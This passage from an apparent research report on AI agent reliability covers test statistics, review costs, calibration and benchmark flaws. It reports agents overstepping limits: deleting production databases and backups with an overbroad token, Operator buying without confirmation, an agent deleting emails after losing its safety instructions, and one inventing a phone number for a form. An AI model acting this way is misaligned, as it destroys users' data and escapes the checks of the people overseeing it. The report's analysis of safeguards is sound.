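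Those rates are not estimates for ordinary use either, because some of the tasks include planted instructions or impersonators. But they count only harmful actions, not actions the agent forgot to take. The top five models in the OpenClaw harness, which date from early 2026, had unsafe action rates of 7% to 23%, with no consistent relation to how well they did on other tasks. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

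### Losses outside the laboratory

In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the data a running service depends on. Rabanser and colleagues note that the assistant's instructions forbade this. Those instructions were text for the model to follow, and the assistant was still technically able to delete the data. The researchers argue that grading the severity of the agent's errors and testing the prohibition in different wordings could have exposed the danger before release. This is plausible, but they made the argument after the event and did not test Replit's agent.

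A better documented case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* gives the founder Jer Crane's account. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes away from live data. When a problem with login credentials stopped it, the agent tried to solve the problem on its own, using an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that gave broad powers over the company's systems at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent deleted a storage volume with one command, for which Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

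The volume also held the backups, so they disappeared with the data, and the most recent usable copy was months old. According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, the deletion took nine seconds and removed three months of reservations. Geo News also reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but Techzine describes manual reconstruction and data that the company could not fully restore. The articles may reflect different stages of the recovery.

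Both outlets also report the agent's own explanation, that it guessed instead of checking. The model generated this explanation afterwards, in response to a question, so it may not describe what actually led to the action. The token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups are firmer evidence about the cause.

These losses have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to a report on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The developer had given the agent unlimited rights, and backups restored only part of the data. Two later reports are less certain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent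 reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server.

These cases show that agents can cause severe losses without an attacker. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has counted the comparable jobs that ended without damage. Controlled tests can provide such a count, but only if they are large enough.

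### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a company tests an agent 100 times and it never deletes anything it shouldn't. If the true rate of such failures is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 3% for the company's 100 tests.

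| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent that fails 3% of the time would still get through 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty, so 100 clean runs can't rule out that rate. The 3% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the agent's true failure rate may be zero.

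Even one severe failure in 10,000 jobs may be too many. A company that gives an agent 200 jobs every working day gives it about 50,000 a year, so it could expect five severe failures annually at that rate. A test of 130 runs, the size of the Princeton team's protocol for the airline tasks, would have only a 1.3% chance of producing even one.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. After a single failure, the company would need about 47,000 runs in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

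Running an agent 30,000 times is not prohibitively expensive for everyday tasks. Koc and colleagues estimate that a ShellBench run costs $1.10 on average with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, 30,000 runs would cost about $33,000 with Astra or $5,700 with Sol, not including grading. It is harder to find 30,000 realistic jobs that differ from one another.

Safety-critical industries have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Engineers would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, to show by testing alone that an aircraft meets the limit mentioned earlier. Safety standards in these industries therefore also govern how engineers design and develop a system, with stricter requirements where a failure would be worse.

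### Why repeats don't count in full

The 3/n rule assumes that each run is an independent sample of the work the agent will do. Repeated runs of one task do not meet this condition because they share the same files, permissions and hazards.

The PocketOS deletion required both a credentials problem and an overly permissive token that the agent could access. Suppose a comparable hazard exists in one real job in 1,000, and the agent causes a disaster whenever it encounters one. A benchmark with 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of not including the hazard. If it doesn't include it, a researcher could run every task 300 times and record 30,000 runs without a disaster, but still not learn how the agent handles the hazard.

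Ten of ShellBench's 362 safety criteria account for 39% of its safety failures, and agents failed 170 of the criteria only on runs that left no files. Repeating a task whose criteria almost every agent meets adds little information about the danger in other tasks.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this problem. A test with n runs in total, including m runs of each task, is worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. Here ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. Astra's passes and fails on ShellBench imply a correlation of about 0.6. The table applies that value to a benchmark with 100 tasks and no failures.

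| Runs of each task | Total runs | Bound if all runs were independent | Equivalent independent runs | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 156 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 166 | 1.8% |

Repeating these 100 tasks can never provide more information than about 167 independent runs. By the same calculation, five runs on each of the 26 airline tasks provide as much information as about 38 independent runs, so if none ended in disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate would be roughly 8%. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlation for disasters may differ from the correlation for ordinary failures and can't be estimated from a test with no disasters. Repeats are still useful for finding harm that an agent does only occasionally on the same task, but finding hazards that are absent from most jobs requires more varied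 tasks.

A company can also test known hazards directly. It could set up 100 different jobs in which the agent runs into a credentials problem and finds a powerful token nearby. If the agent causes no damage in any of them, the upper bound on its rate of damage in that situation is 3%. If such situations arise in one job in 1,000, the risk from them is at most about 3 in 100,000 jobs. This method depends on a good estimate of how common the hazard is, and it covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

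### Limiting the damage

A company can reduce its losses from agent errors without waiting for a more reliable model. At PocketOS, the same wrong decision could have done much less damage. A token restricted to its intended purpose would have blocked the deletion, and a confirmation step outside the agent's control would have given a person the chance to stop it. Backups from the previous night, stored in a separate account that the agent could not reach, would have limited the loss to a day's reservations.

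Permissions offer the most direct protection because they work even when the agent doesn't follow instructions. The finance manager's agent can reconcile invoices with read-only access to the bank data and the supplier ledger, writing its results to a new file. It may still get the total wrong, but it can't damage the originals. Instructions are weaker protection because an agent can lose them. Li and colleagues cite a case in which software shortened an agent's working history, removing its safety instructions, and the agent then deleted hundreds of emails.

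Restrictions have to apply to the actions that do the harm. The version of OpenClaw that Li and colleagues tested lets agents use only six shell commands by default, and approvals for exceptions expire after 30 minutes. Agents still took unsafe actions. A likely reason is that one permitted command can send many different requests to an email or file service, including harmless searches and permanent deletions. Limiting the commands does not help much unless the service also limits what the agent's account may do.

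Approval steps keep a person involved in decisions that could cause serious harm. For example, the software can let an agent draft a payment but require the manager to release it. This protects the company only if the agent can't skip the approval and the manager understands what she is approving. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. An approval request that shows only a technical command is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the command deletes. People who see dozens of requests a day for trivial actions may stop reading them.

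Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which several of the same researchers sent to a US government standards body, recommends ways to undo an agent's actions. It calls them especially important where an agent works without human review. One way is to save a snapshot of the files before each job, as Li and colleagues do with their simulated services. Restoring a snapshot also removes any changes other people have made since, so a shared ledger needs a record of each change that lets someone reverse one without losing the others.

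Backups work best when the damage is obvious. If an agent silently changes amounts in a ledger, as in the document-editing tests described earlier, the company may replace its good backups with damaged ones before anyone finds the error. It needs to keep older versions for at least as long as errors are likely to go unnoticed.

Some actions cannot be undone. A company can ask a supplier to return a duplicate payment, but the supplier may refuse or go bankrupt, and someone who has read a confidential email will still know what it said. For payments, the bank can enforce a daily limit on the agent's account. If the limit is £1,000 and someone checks the account every morning, an agent that pays the wrong supplier all day can lose at most £1,000 before someone has a chance to stop it.

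## Detecting errors and the cost of checking

A daily payment limit protects a company only if someone checks the account, and that person's time costs money. The cost of checking often determines whether an agent is worth using. An agent that finds the right contract in six searches out of ten can still save time if a person can tell at a glance whether the contract is right. An agent that succeeds more often may still cost more overall if its mistakes look like good work and nobody notices them until they do damage.

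### The delegation sum

Suppose an analyst charges $100 for a monthly reconciliation. An agent can attempt the job for $1, and the finance manager's time to check the result costs $20. If she finds a failure, the analyst does the job from scratch. If she misses one, the company suffers a loss, such as a duplicate payment. The average cost of delegating the job is then:

agent + checking + (failure rate × share caught × cost of redoing) + (failure rate × share missed × loss)

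An agent with a 60% success rate fails on 40% of jobs. If the manager catches every failure, redoing the work costs an average of 0.4 × $100, or $40 per job, and the total is $61. If she misses a fifth of the failures and each missed failure costs the company $1,000, the total is $133, so the company would do better to leave the job to the analyst.

| Success rate | Failures missed | Agent and checking | Redoing caught failures | Losses from missed failures | Total |
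|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | $21 | $40 | $0 | $61 |
| 60% | one fifth | $21 | $32 | $80 | $133 |
| 70% | one fifth | $21 | $24 | $60 | $105 |
| 70% | two fifths | $21 | $18 | $120 | $159 |

With a 60% success rate, the agent saves money only if the manager misses fewer than about 11% of its failures. Replacing it with an agent that succeeds 70% of the time helps if she catches the same share of the new agent's failures. If she misses more than about 30% of them, the new agent costs more than $133 and leaves the company worse off despite its higher success rate.

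This could easily happen, because stronger models' mistakes are often harder to see, as they were on AA-Briefcase. The manager also has good reason to read carefully while finding a mistake in four reports out of ten, but may start to skim once they rarely find one.

Checking every job isn't always worthwhile. With a 99% success rate, a $20 check that catches four in five failures would save only about $7 per job. But with a 60% success rate, skipping the check would raise the average cost to $401, nearly all of it from losses. The calculation leaves out good work that the manager wrongly rejects. If she sends back a tenth of the correct reconciliations, redoing them adds $6 per job.

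### GDPval's estimate of the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for the 220 expert-graded tasks in GDPval. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, which cost $361 at typical wages for the occupation. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes and cost $86. In their main scenarios, an expert tries the model, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the work isn't good enough. The calculation uses the model's win rate against human experts as the chance that its work would be acceptable.

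The table shows how many times cheaper each approach is than having an expert do the work unaided. A figure below 1 means using the model costs more.

| Model | Win rate | No review | Try once, then redo | Keep retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

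An attempt by GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. Adding $86 for review and 61% of $361 for redoing rejected work brings the total to about $307, which is 15% less than having the expert do the work alone. Using GPT-4o would have cost more than having the expert work alone. The break-even win rate is about 24%, because review costs about 24% as much as doing the work.

Newer models would save more than these older ones, but the cost of review limits how much more. Even if a model's work were always acceptable, expert review at $86 per deliverable would limit the cost reduction to a factor of about 4.2. Reducing review time would raise that limit far more than making the model cheaper.

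The figures for retrying are harder to believe. They assume that each attempt at a task has the same chance of success, but the repeated runs described earlier show that agents tend to fail the same tasks each time. On a task the model can't do, the expert would review one failed attempt after another. Patwardhan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, since a person would improve the request after a bad attempt and get faster at reviewing.

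Unlike the delegation sum, the calculation has no term for missed failures. It assumes that the reviewer recognises all bad work and accepts all good work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some fields. In their follow-up study of GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 3% of experts' ratings were in the worst category, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. With a 39% win rate, that would be nearly 2% of all deliverables. If reviewers missed all of these, an average loss of just over $3,300 each would cancel the saving.

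The review time may also be wrong for ordinary office use, because it comes from graders who had at least two deliverables to compare. A manager has less to read but has no human version to show what the agent left out. In some other ways, the calculation makes the agent look worse than it should. It leaves out what companies pay to review human work and the cost of human work that is sometimes unusable. It also assumes that the expert redoes everything that lost to the human version, although other experts considered much of that work acceptable.

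### Choosing which work to check

The manager could spend less on checking if she knew which jobs were likely to be wrong. She might be able to identify them from the agent's stated confidence, depending on its calibration (how closely it matches the agent's actual success rate) and its discrimination (how well it separates correct jobs from wrong ones).

Suppose an agent does ten reconciliations, reports 70% confidence in each, and gets seven right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But the three wrong reconciliations have the same score as the seven correct ones. If a manager uses the scores to pick three to check, she will find on average only 0.9 of the three errors, the same as if she had picked at random.

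Now suppose another agent also gets seven right, but reports 95% confidence in each of those and 30% in each of the three it gets wrong. She can find every error by checking only the three with low confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues measure these qualities with three scores, each from 0 to 1. For calibration, they group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and find the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties conventionally count as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. Their Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

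| Score | Always 70% | 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that helps the manager has the lower calibration score. Its 30% confidence was too high for jobs that all failed, and its 95% confidence was slightly too low for jobs that all succeeded. These errors do no harm if she only needs to know which jobs to check first. Calibration matters more when she wants to set a fixed rule, such as paying without review whenever confidence exceeds 95%.

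The Princeton team's overall reliability average measures predictability only by the Brier score, which can rise without any improvement in discrimination. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence would score about 0.95, although its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which jobs to check.

Discrimination has to be very good before skipping checks saves money. Suppose a manager has 100 jobs at the prices given earlier, the success rate is 60%, and she catches every failure in the jobs she checks. Checking every job gives an average cost of $61 per job. If all 40 failures are among the 50 jobs with the lowest confidence, she can check only those, and the average falls to $51. If confidence is the same for every job and she checks 50 at random, she misses about 20 failures and the average rises to $231. Checking half the jobs saves $1,000 in total, but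 each missed failure costs $900 more than a caught one, so the saving disappears if even two of the 50 unchecked jobs are wrong.

### How well agents recognise their failures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured confidence by giving each agent the full record of its run and asking it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. More sophisticated methods exist, such as inspecting a model's internal probabilities or training a separate model to predict failure, but the team used self-assessment because it is the method available to ordinary users of the leading models.

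Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service test τ-bench but not on the general-assistant test GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. These are trends over time, and comparing the scores themselves leads to a different conclusion.

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Better than on τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5 among the best | Severe overconfidence in all agents, a little less in newer Claude models |
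| Trend in discrimination | No clear improvement, and some decline | General improvement |
| Value of confidence for choosing what to check | Modest for most models | None for most models, modest for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 |

The last row comes from a direct test in which Rabanser and colleagues kept only the answers an agent was most confident in and checked whether accuracy rose. On GAIA it usually did, particularly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if answers had been kept at random. The improvement on τ-bench therefore started from a very low level, and most agents' confidence was still useless for deciding which of their answers to review.

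Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make success easier to predict, and that the simulated customer's replies may give the agent a hint. This could explain the improvement, but not why most models remained at chance level. Part of the reason may be that there are only 26 tasks, so an accurate agent's discrimination score depends on just a few failures.

A faulty answer key can also make an agent look overconfident when it reports high confidence in a correct answer that the benchmark marks wrong. When the Princeton team removed the 24 flawed tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved for almost every agent, mainly because calibration improved. Tests of office work that use fallible judge models could have the same problem.

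This evidence does not support letting an agent decide by itself which of its work a person should see. Confidence could help the manager choose what to read first on GAIA, but most agents' confidence would not have helped her do so on τ-bench.

### What happened to review in software companies

The best field evidence on checking comes from programming, where companies keep records of who reviewed what. Developers usually change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before they are added.

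In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after switching to AI tools with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

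The company reached its target after ten months. Some of the increase may have had other causes. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two alternative methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

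| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company kept up with the extra work mainly by having people look at less of it. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Pull requests the company labelled AI-authored also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than others by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size.

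He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality, as might happen if more errors got through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after completing an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

But a reversal happens only when someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. In terms of the delegation sum, the company checked less and saw no increase in the failures it caught later. The number it missed is unknown, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

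*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects, likewise found no broad decline in code quality after developers adopted AI. Bug fixes made up a larger share of changes, apparently because developers made fewer changes overall, and automated test results stayed stable. These findings make a general collapse in quality less likely, but the study used signals similar to those in the company's records and could have missed the same kinds of error.

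*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads and a survey of others. It reports that fatigue can lead reviewers to read superficially or skip reviews. Developers said that AI reviewers improved quality and speed, yet those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, because overloaded teams have the most reason to adopt it, and a survey can't separate that tendency from the effect of the tool.

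### From more code to more software

If checking and other human work hold up production, a large increase in code should lead to a smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before many people had the tools.

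After adopting every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and put out 30% more software releases. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but their total use in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates how much of the increase in commits is lost before release. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT Sloan, that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for unsupervised agents, because these agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore reflects only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. With those tools, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

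Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that extra code adds little unless people also do more of the later work. This fits what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the later work includes testing the product, deciding whether it is ready and finding users, as well as review. New apps may get little use because their quality is poor or because people take time to discover them, and the data can't show which. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so careful matching reduces the risk of bias but can't eliminate it.

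### Checking work that has no automatic tests

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, the field where generative AI is most advanced. One reason for caution is that software changes are easier to check and undo. Programmers can run thousands of automatic tests in minutes, see exactly which lines an agent changed, and restore the previous version. A manager with a 20-page report on suppliers can do none of this by default. The flat reversal rate at one software company is therefore weak evidence that an accounts department could safely halve its review.

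The pressure on reviewers is more likely to extend to office work. If an agent lets analysts produce twice as many reports and the same manager has to approve them all, she has half as long for each. Her problem could be worse than a programmer's, because no test suite catches the simple errors before she starts reading. Some office work would put less pressure on reviewers, though. A mistake in an internal memo may do little harm, and some financial tasks have built-in checks, such as a closing balance that must agree with the bank statement.

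Demirer and colleagues cite controlled studies of other occupations, including customer support, law, consulting and writing. They report that most found productivity gains of 15% to 50%, mainly with older technology (autocomplete and chatbots). In a field experiment on knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, performance fell on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That would happen if people accepted wrong answers without noticing. But an experiment with a chatbot can't show how much work it takes to check a long job by an agent that has gone through hundreds of files.

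Companies can make office work quicker to check by requiring agents to show where their figures came from. If each total in a reconciliation links to the invoices behind it, the manager can verify a few in minutes without searching the mailbox. The ShellBench criteria that failed agents for not naming their sources therefore serve a practical purpose. Links don't reveal an invoice that the agent never opened, so the manager would also need an independent count of the invoices received.

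A company can also measure how many failures its reviewers miss by redoing a random sample of the work they approved. If a manager misses a fifth of the 60% agent's failures, she approves 68 of every 100 reconciliations, and eight of those are wrong. If the analyst redid 50 approved reconciliations chosen at random, he would find about six errors on average. That would cost $5,000, which is reasonable for a company with thousands of such jobs a year but not for one with a dozen.

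## Whether benchmarks understate useful performance

In the delegation example above, a manager who misses a fifth of the agent's failures saves money only if the agent succeeds more than about 72% of the time. If the agent scored 62% on a test, she would decide not to use it. But if the test was too harsh and the agent's work would be good enough on 75% of jobs, she would be turning down a saving of about $9 per job.

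Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both understate and overstate what agents do in practice. They point out that an agent may fail a benchmark task because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website's check that the visitor is human. Benchmark designers also run hundreds of tasks, so they have to keep budgets low, and they can't have a person standing by to help. Four of these researchers also worked on the Princeton reliability study, so companies that sell agents are not the only ones claiming that benchmarks understate performance.

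Other researchers' findings suggest more reasons why benchmarks may understate useful performance. Tests fail finished work over details that some users wouldn't mind, and sometimes the test itself is wrong. Few tests show how a professional would have scored on the same tasks. By the time the results appear, developers have often released a better model. If all of this is true, an agent that scores 60% could be much more useful than that figure suggests.

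### The dinner task

ShellBench's restaurant task, described earlier, shows how much strict grading can matter. The user, Zainab, wants one restaurant where four friends can eat that evening at their usual price. Her folders hold 180 files. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event. Baan Thai has a free table, but at its more distant branch. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a table and noted the guests' allergies.

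Agents almost always chose Kesar Kitchen, the right answer, but 331 of their 531 runs failed solely because the agent did not name the required files. Koc and colleagues note that these runs got the same grade as a run that sent the friends to a closed restaurant.

However, Zainab had asked for "the exact files you used", so these agents left out part of what she requested. With the file names, she could confirm the booking in a minute instead of searching 180 files. The rubric is still stricter than many users would be. It requires five records, including a spreadsheet of past restaurant bills, and giving the restaurant and time does not count as citing the booking email. In one failed run, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the required sources. An omission like that would cause Zainab little trouble, and a follow-up question might have fixed it.

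The dinner task is an extreme case. Without the criterion on sources, its pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%. Koc and colleagues also rescored the benchmark without such criteria, and then without the criteria about outdated information as well.

| Model | Published pass@1 | Without source criteria | Without source or outdated-information criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
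| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 31.9% | 38.4% |

Removing the source criteria raised the 12 models' scores by an average of 11 points. Astra's score rose by eight points, so missing sources alone account for about a fifth of its failures. The criteria on outdated information are harder to dismiss, because someone who plans a journey from an old timetable may miss the train. Astra still failed a quarter of its runs when both kinds of criteria were removed. Strict grading fails a good deal of usable work, but most of Astra's failures have other causes.

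### Faulty tests

Some tests reject work that is right by any standard. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors. An agent that handled every customer correctly could have scored as little as 52% if all 24 faulty tasks had counted against it. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with those on the 26 sound tasks, accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks across agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The faulty tasks had made the agents look less accurate than they were, but did not explain why the agents' results varied.

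The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. An agent reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138.

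In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description mentioned only one mathematical bug, but the tests also required fixes for two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

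OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full set. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could have accounted for most of the remaining failures.

But a faulty test makes a score too low only when it rejects good work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR showed maintainers of three of the open-source projects 31 code changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found an acceptable change for only one of the 27. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as 19%, and maintainers also reject working code for poor style. Even so, the result suggests that much of the work these tests reject would have been unacceptable anyway.

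Replacing a benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a substitute, but according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults, including overly strict tests, in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### Mistakes by the judge model

In the human check described earlier, people disagreed with 20% of the fails and 6% of the passes given by ShellBench's judge model. A fail was therefore more likely to be wrong than a pass, which seems to support the view that scores are too low.

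Under all-or-nothing grading, however, a run should pass only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, close to ShellBench's median of 7.5, and the judge's mistakes are independent. People would then uphold all eight passes in 0.94⁸, or 61%, of the runs that passed. If a run failed only one criterion, the chance that people would overturn that fail and uphold the other seven passes is 0.2 × 0.94⁷, or 13%.

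By this calculation, human graders would take away about 24 of Astra's 62.5 points and add fewer than five. The real figures may be much smaller, because mistakes may cluster on a few ambiguous criteria and the sample was not limited to runs that passed. Nobody has checked whole submissions. But nothing in the available evidence suggests that the judge makes ShellBench's scores too low overall.

### Effort settings

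Most recent models let users choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. Koc and colleagues tested each model at three reasoning levels and averaged the results.

| Model (pass@1) | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.8% | 48.9% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3% | 52.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 56.3% | 58.7% |

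Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points between the lowest and highest effort settings, more than any other model. Its published average is 11 points too low for a user who always chooses the highest setting, but eight points too high for one who always chooses the lowest to save money. The three leading models gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon got worse. Raising the effort setting therefore does little to bring the best agents closer to dependable performance. The argument also doesn't apply to tests that already use maximum effort, such as Mercor's APEX-Agents.

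Better instructions can also improve performance. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect and correct its deliverables, its win rate against human experts rose by five percentage points. They describe gains like this as easy, but a company that didn't give the model such instructions would have missed them.

### Retries, questions and human help

A benchmark usually counts each run separately, but a user who gets a bad result can try again. Averaged across ShellBench's combinations of model and harness, 44.4% of single runs passed, and 61.2% of tasks had at least one pass in three attempts. Only a user who can tell which attempt is right benefits from that 17-point gain. Zainab could easily see that a note had no file names and ask for another. The finance manager would have to redo much of a reconciliation to choose between three different totals. Trying again also doesn't help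 with the other 39% of tasks, on which all three attempts failed.

In most of the tests of office work described earlier, agents can't ask questions, which probably makes their scores lower than they would be if a colleague could answer. In the GDPval experiment with shortened requests, GPT-5 did worse largely because it had trouble working out missing details. A manager could have supplied those in a sentence, but only if the agent had noticed they were missing and asked. The experiment didn't test whether it would, so it can't show how much of the loss a manager's answers would recover.

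Kapoor and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenClaw harness, write a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and publish it in the App Store, with a person available to help. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were not the agent's fault, because Apple's rules required a person or the harness had crashed. The fifth time, the agent had lost track of login details it had been given, and it recovered after asking for help. A benchmark that allowed no help might have recorded the run as a failure, even though the agent did nearly all the work.

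The same run shows the limits of this argument. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the researchers discovered this only when they read the logs. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. Preparing the accounts and software took about eight hours of human work, and the team did two practice runs first. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success under favourable conditions shows what an agent can do but is weak evidence of how it would do on a typical attempt.

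### How people would have scored

An agent that makes mistakes may still be better than the person who would otherwise do the job. The delegation calculation assumed that the analyst's reconciliations were always right. If 5% of them contain an error that nobody catches and that costs $1,000, his work costs $150 per job, including those losses. The agent with a 60% success rate, which looked far too expensive at $133, would cost about $149 after allowing for his mistakes in the jobs he redoes, so the two options would cost about the same.

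The major tests of agents provide little evidence about that human error rate. GDPval comes closest, because experts compare the agent's work with a professional's. But a professional can lose a comparison without making a mistake, and the comparison can't show whether the same person would do equally well on a second attempt. Koc and colleagues report no human pass rate for ShellBench, so we don't know how many human personal assistants would have named all the files in the dinner task. Rabanser and colleagues repeated tasks with models but not with people.

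METR's study of SWE-bench Verified included a human comparison. Maintainers reviewed agents' code and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without being told which was which. They would have accepted only about 68% of the human changes. Their unadjusted acceptance rate for agents' work was 35 percentage points below the agents' test scores. The gap fell to 24 points when METR measured the agents against the human rate instead of 100%. Nearly a third of the apparent shortfall therefore came from holding agents to a standard that accepted human work did not always meet.

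METR cautions against treating this as a fair comparison between people and agents. The human programmers had usually revised their work after feedback, while each agent had one attempt. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, which may have made them stricter or less consistent.

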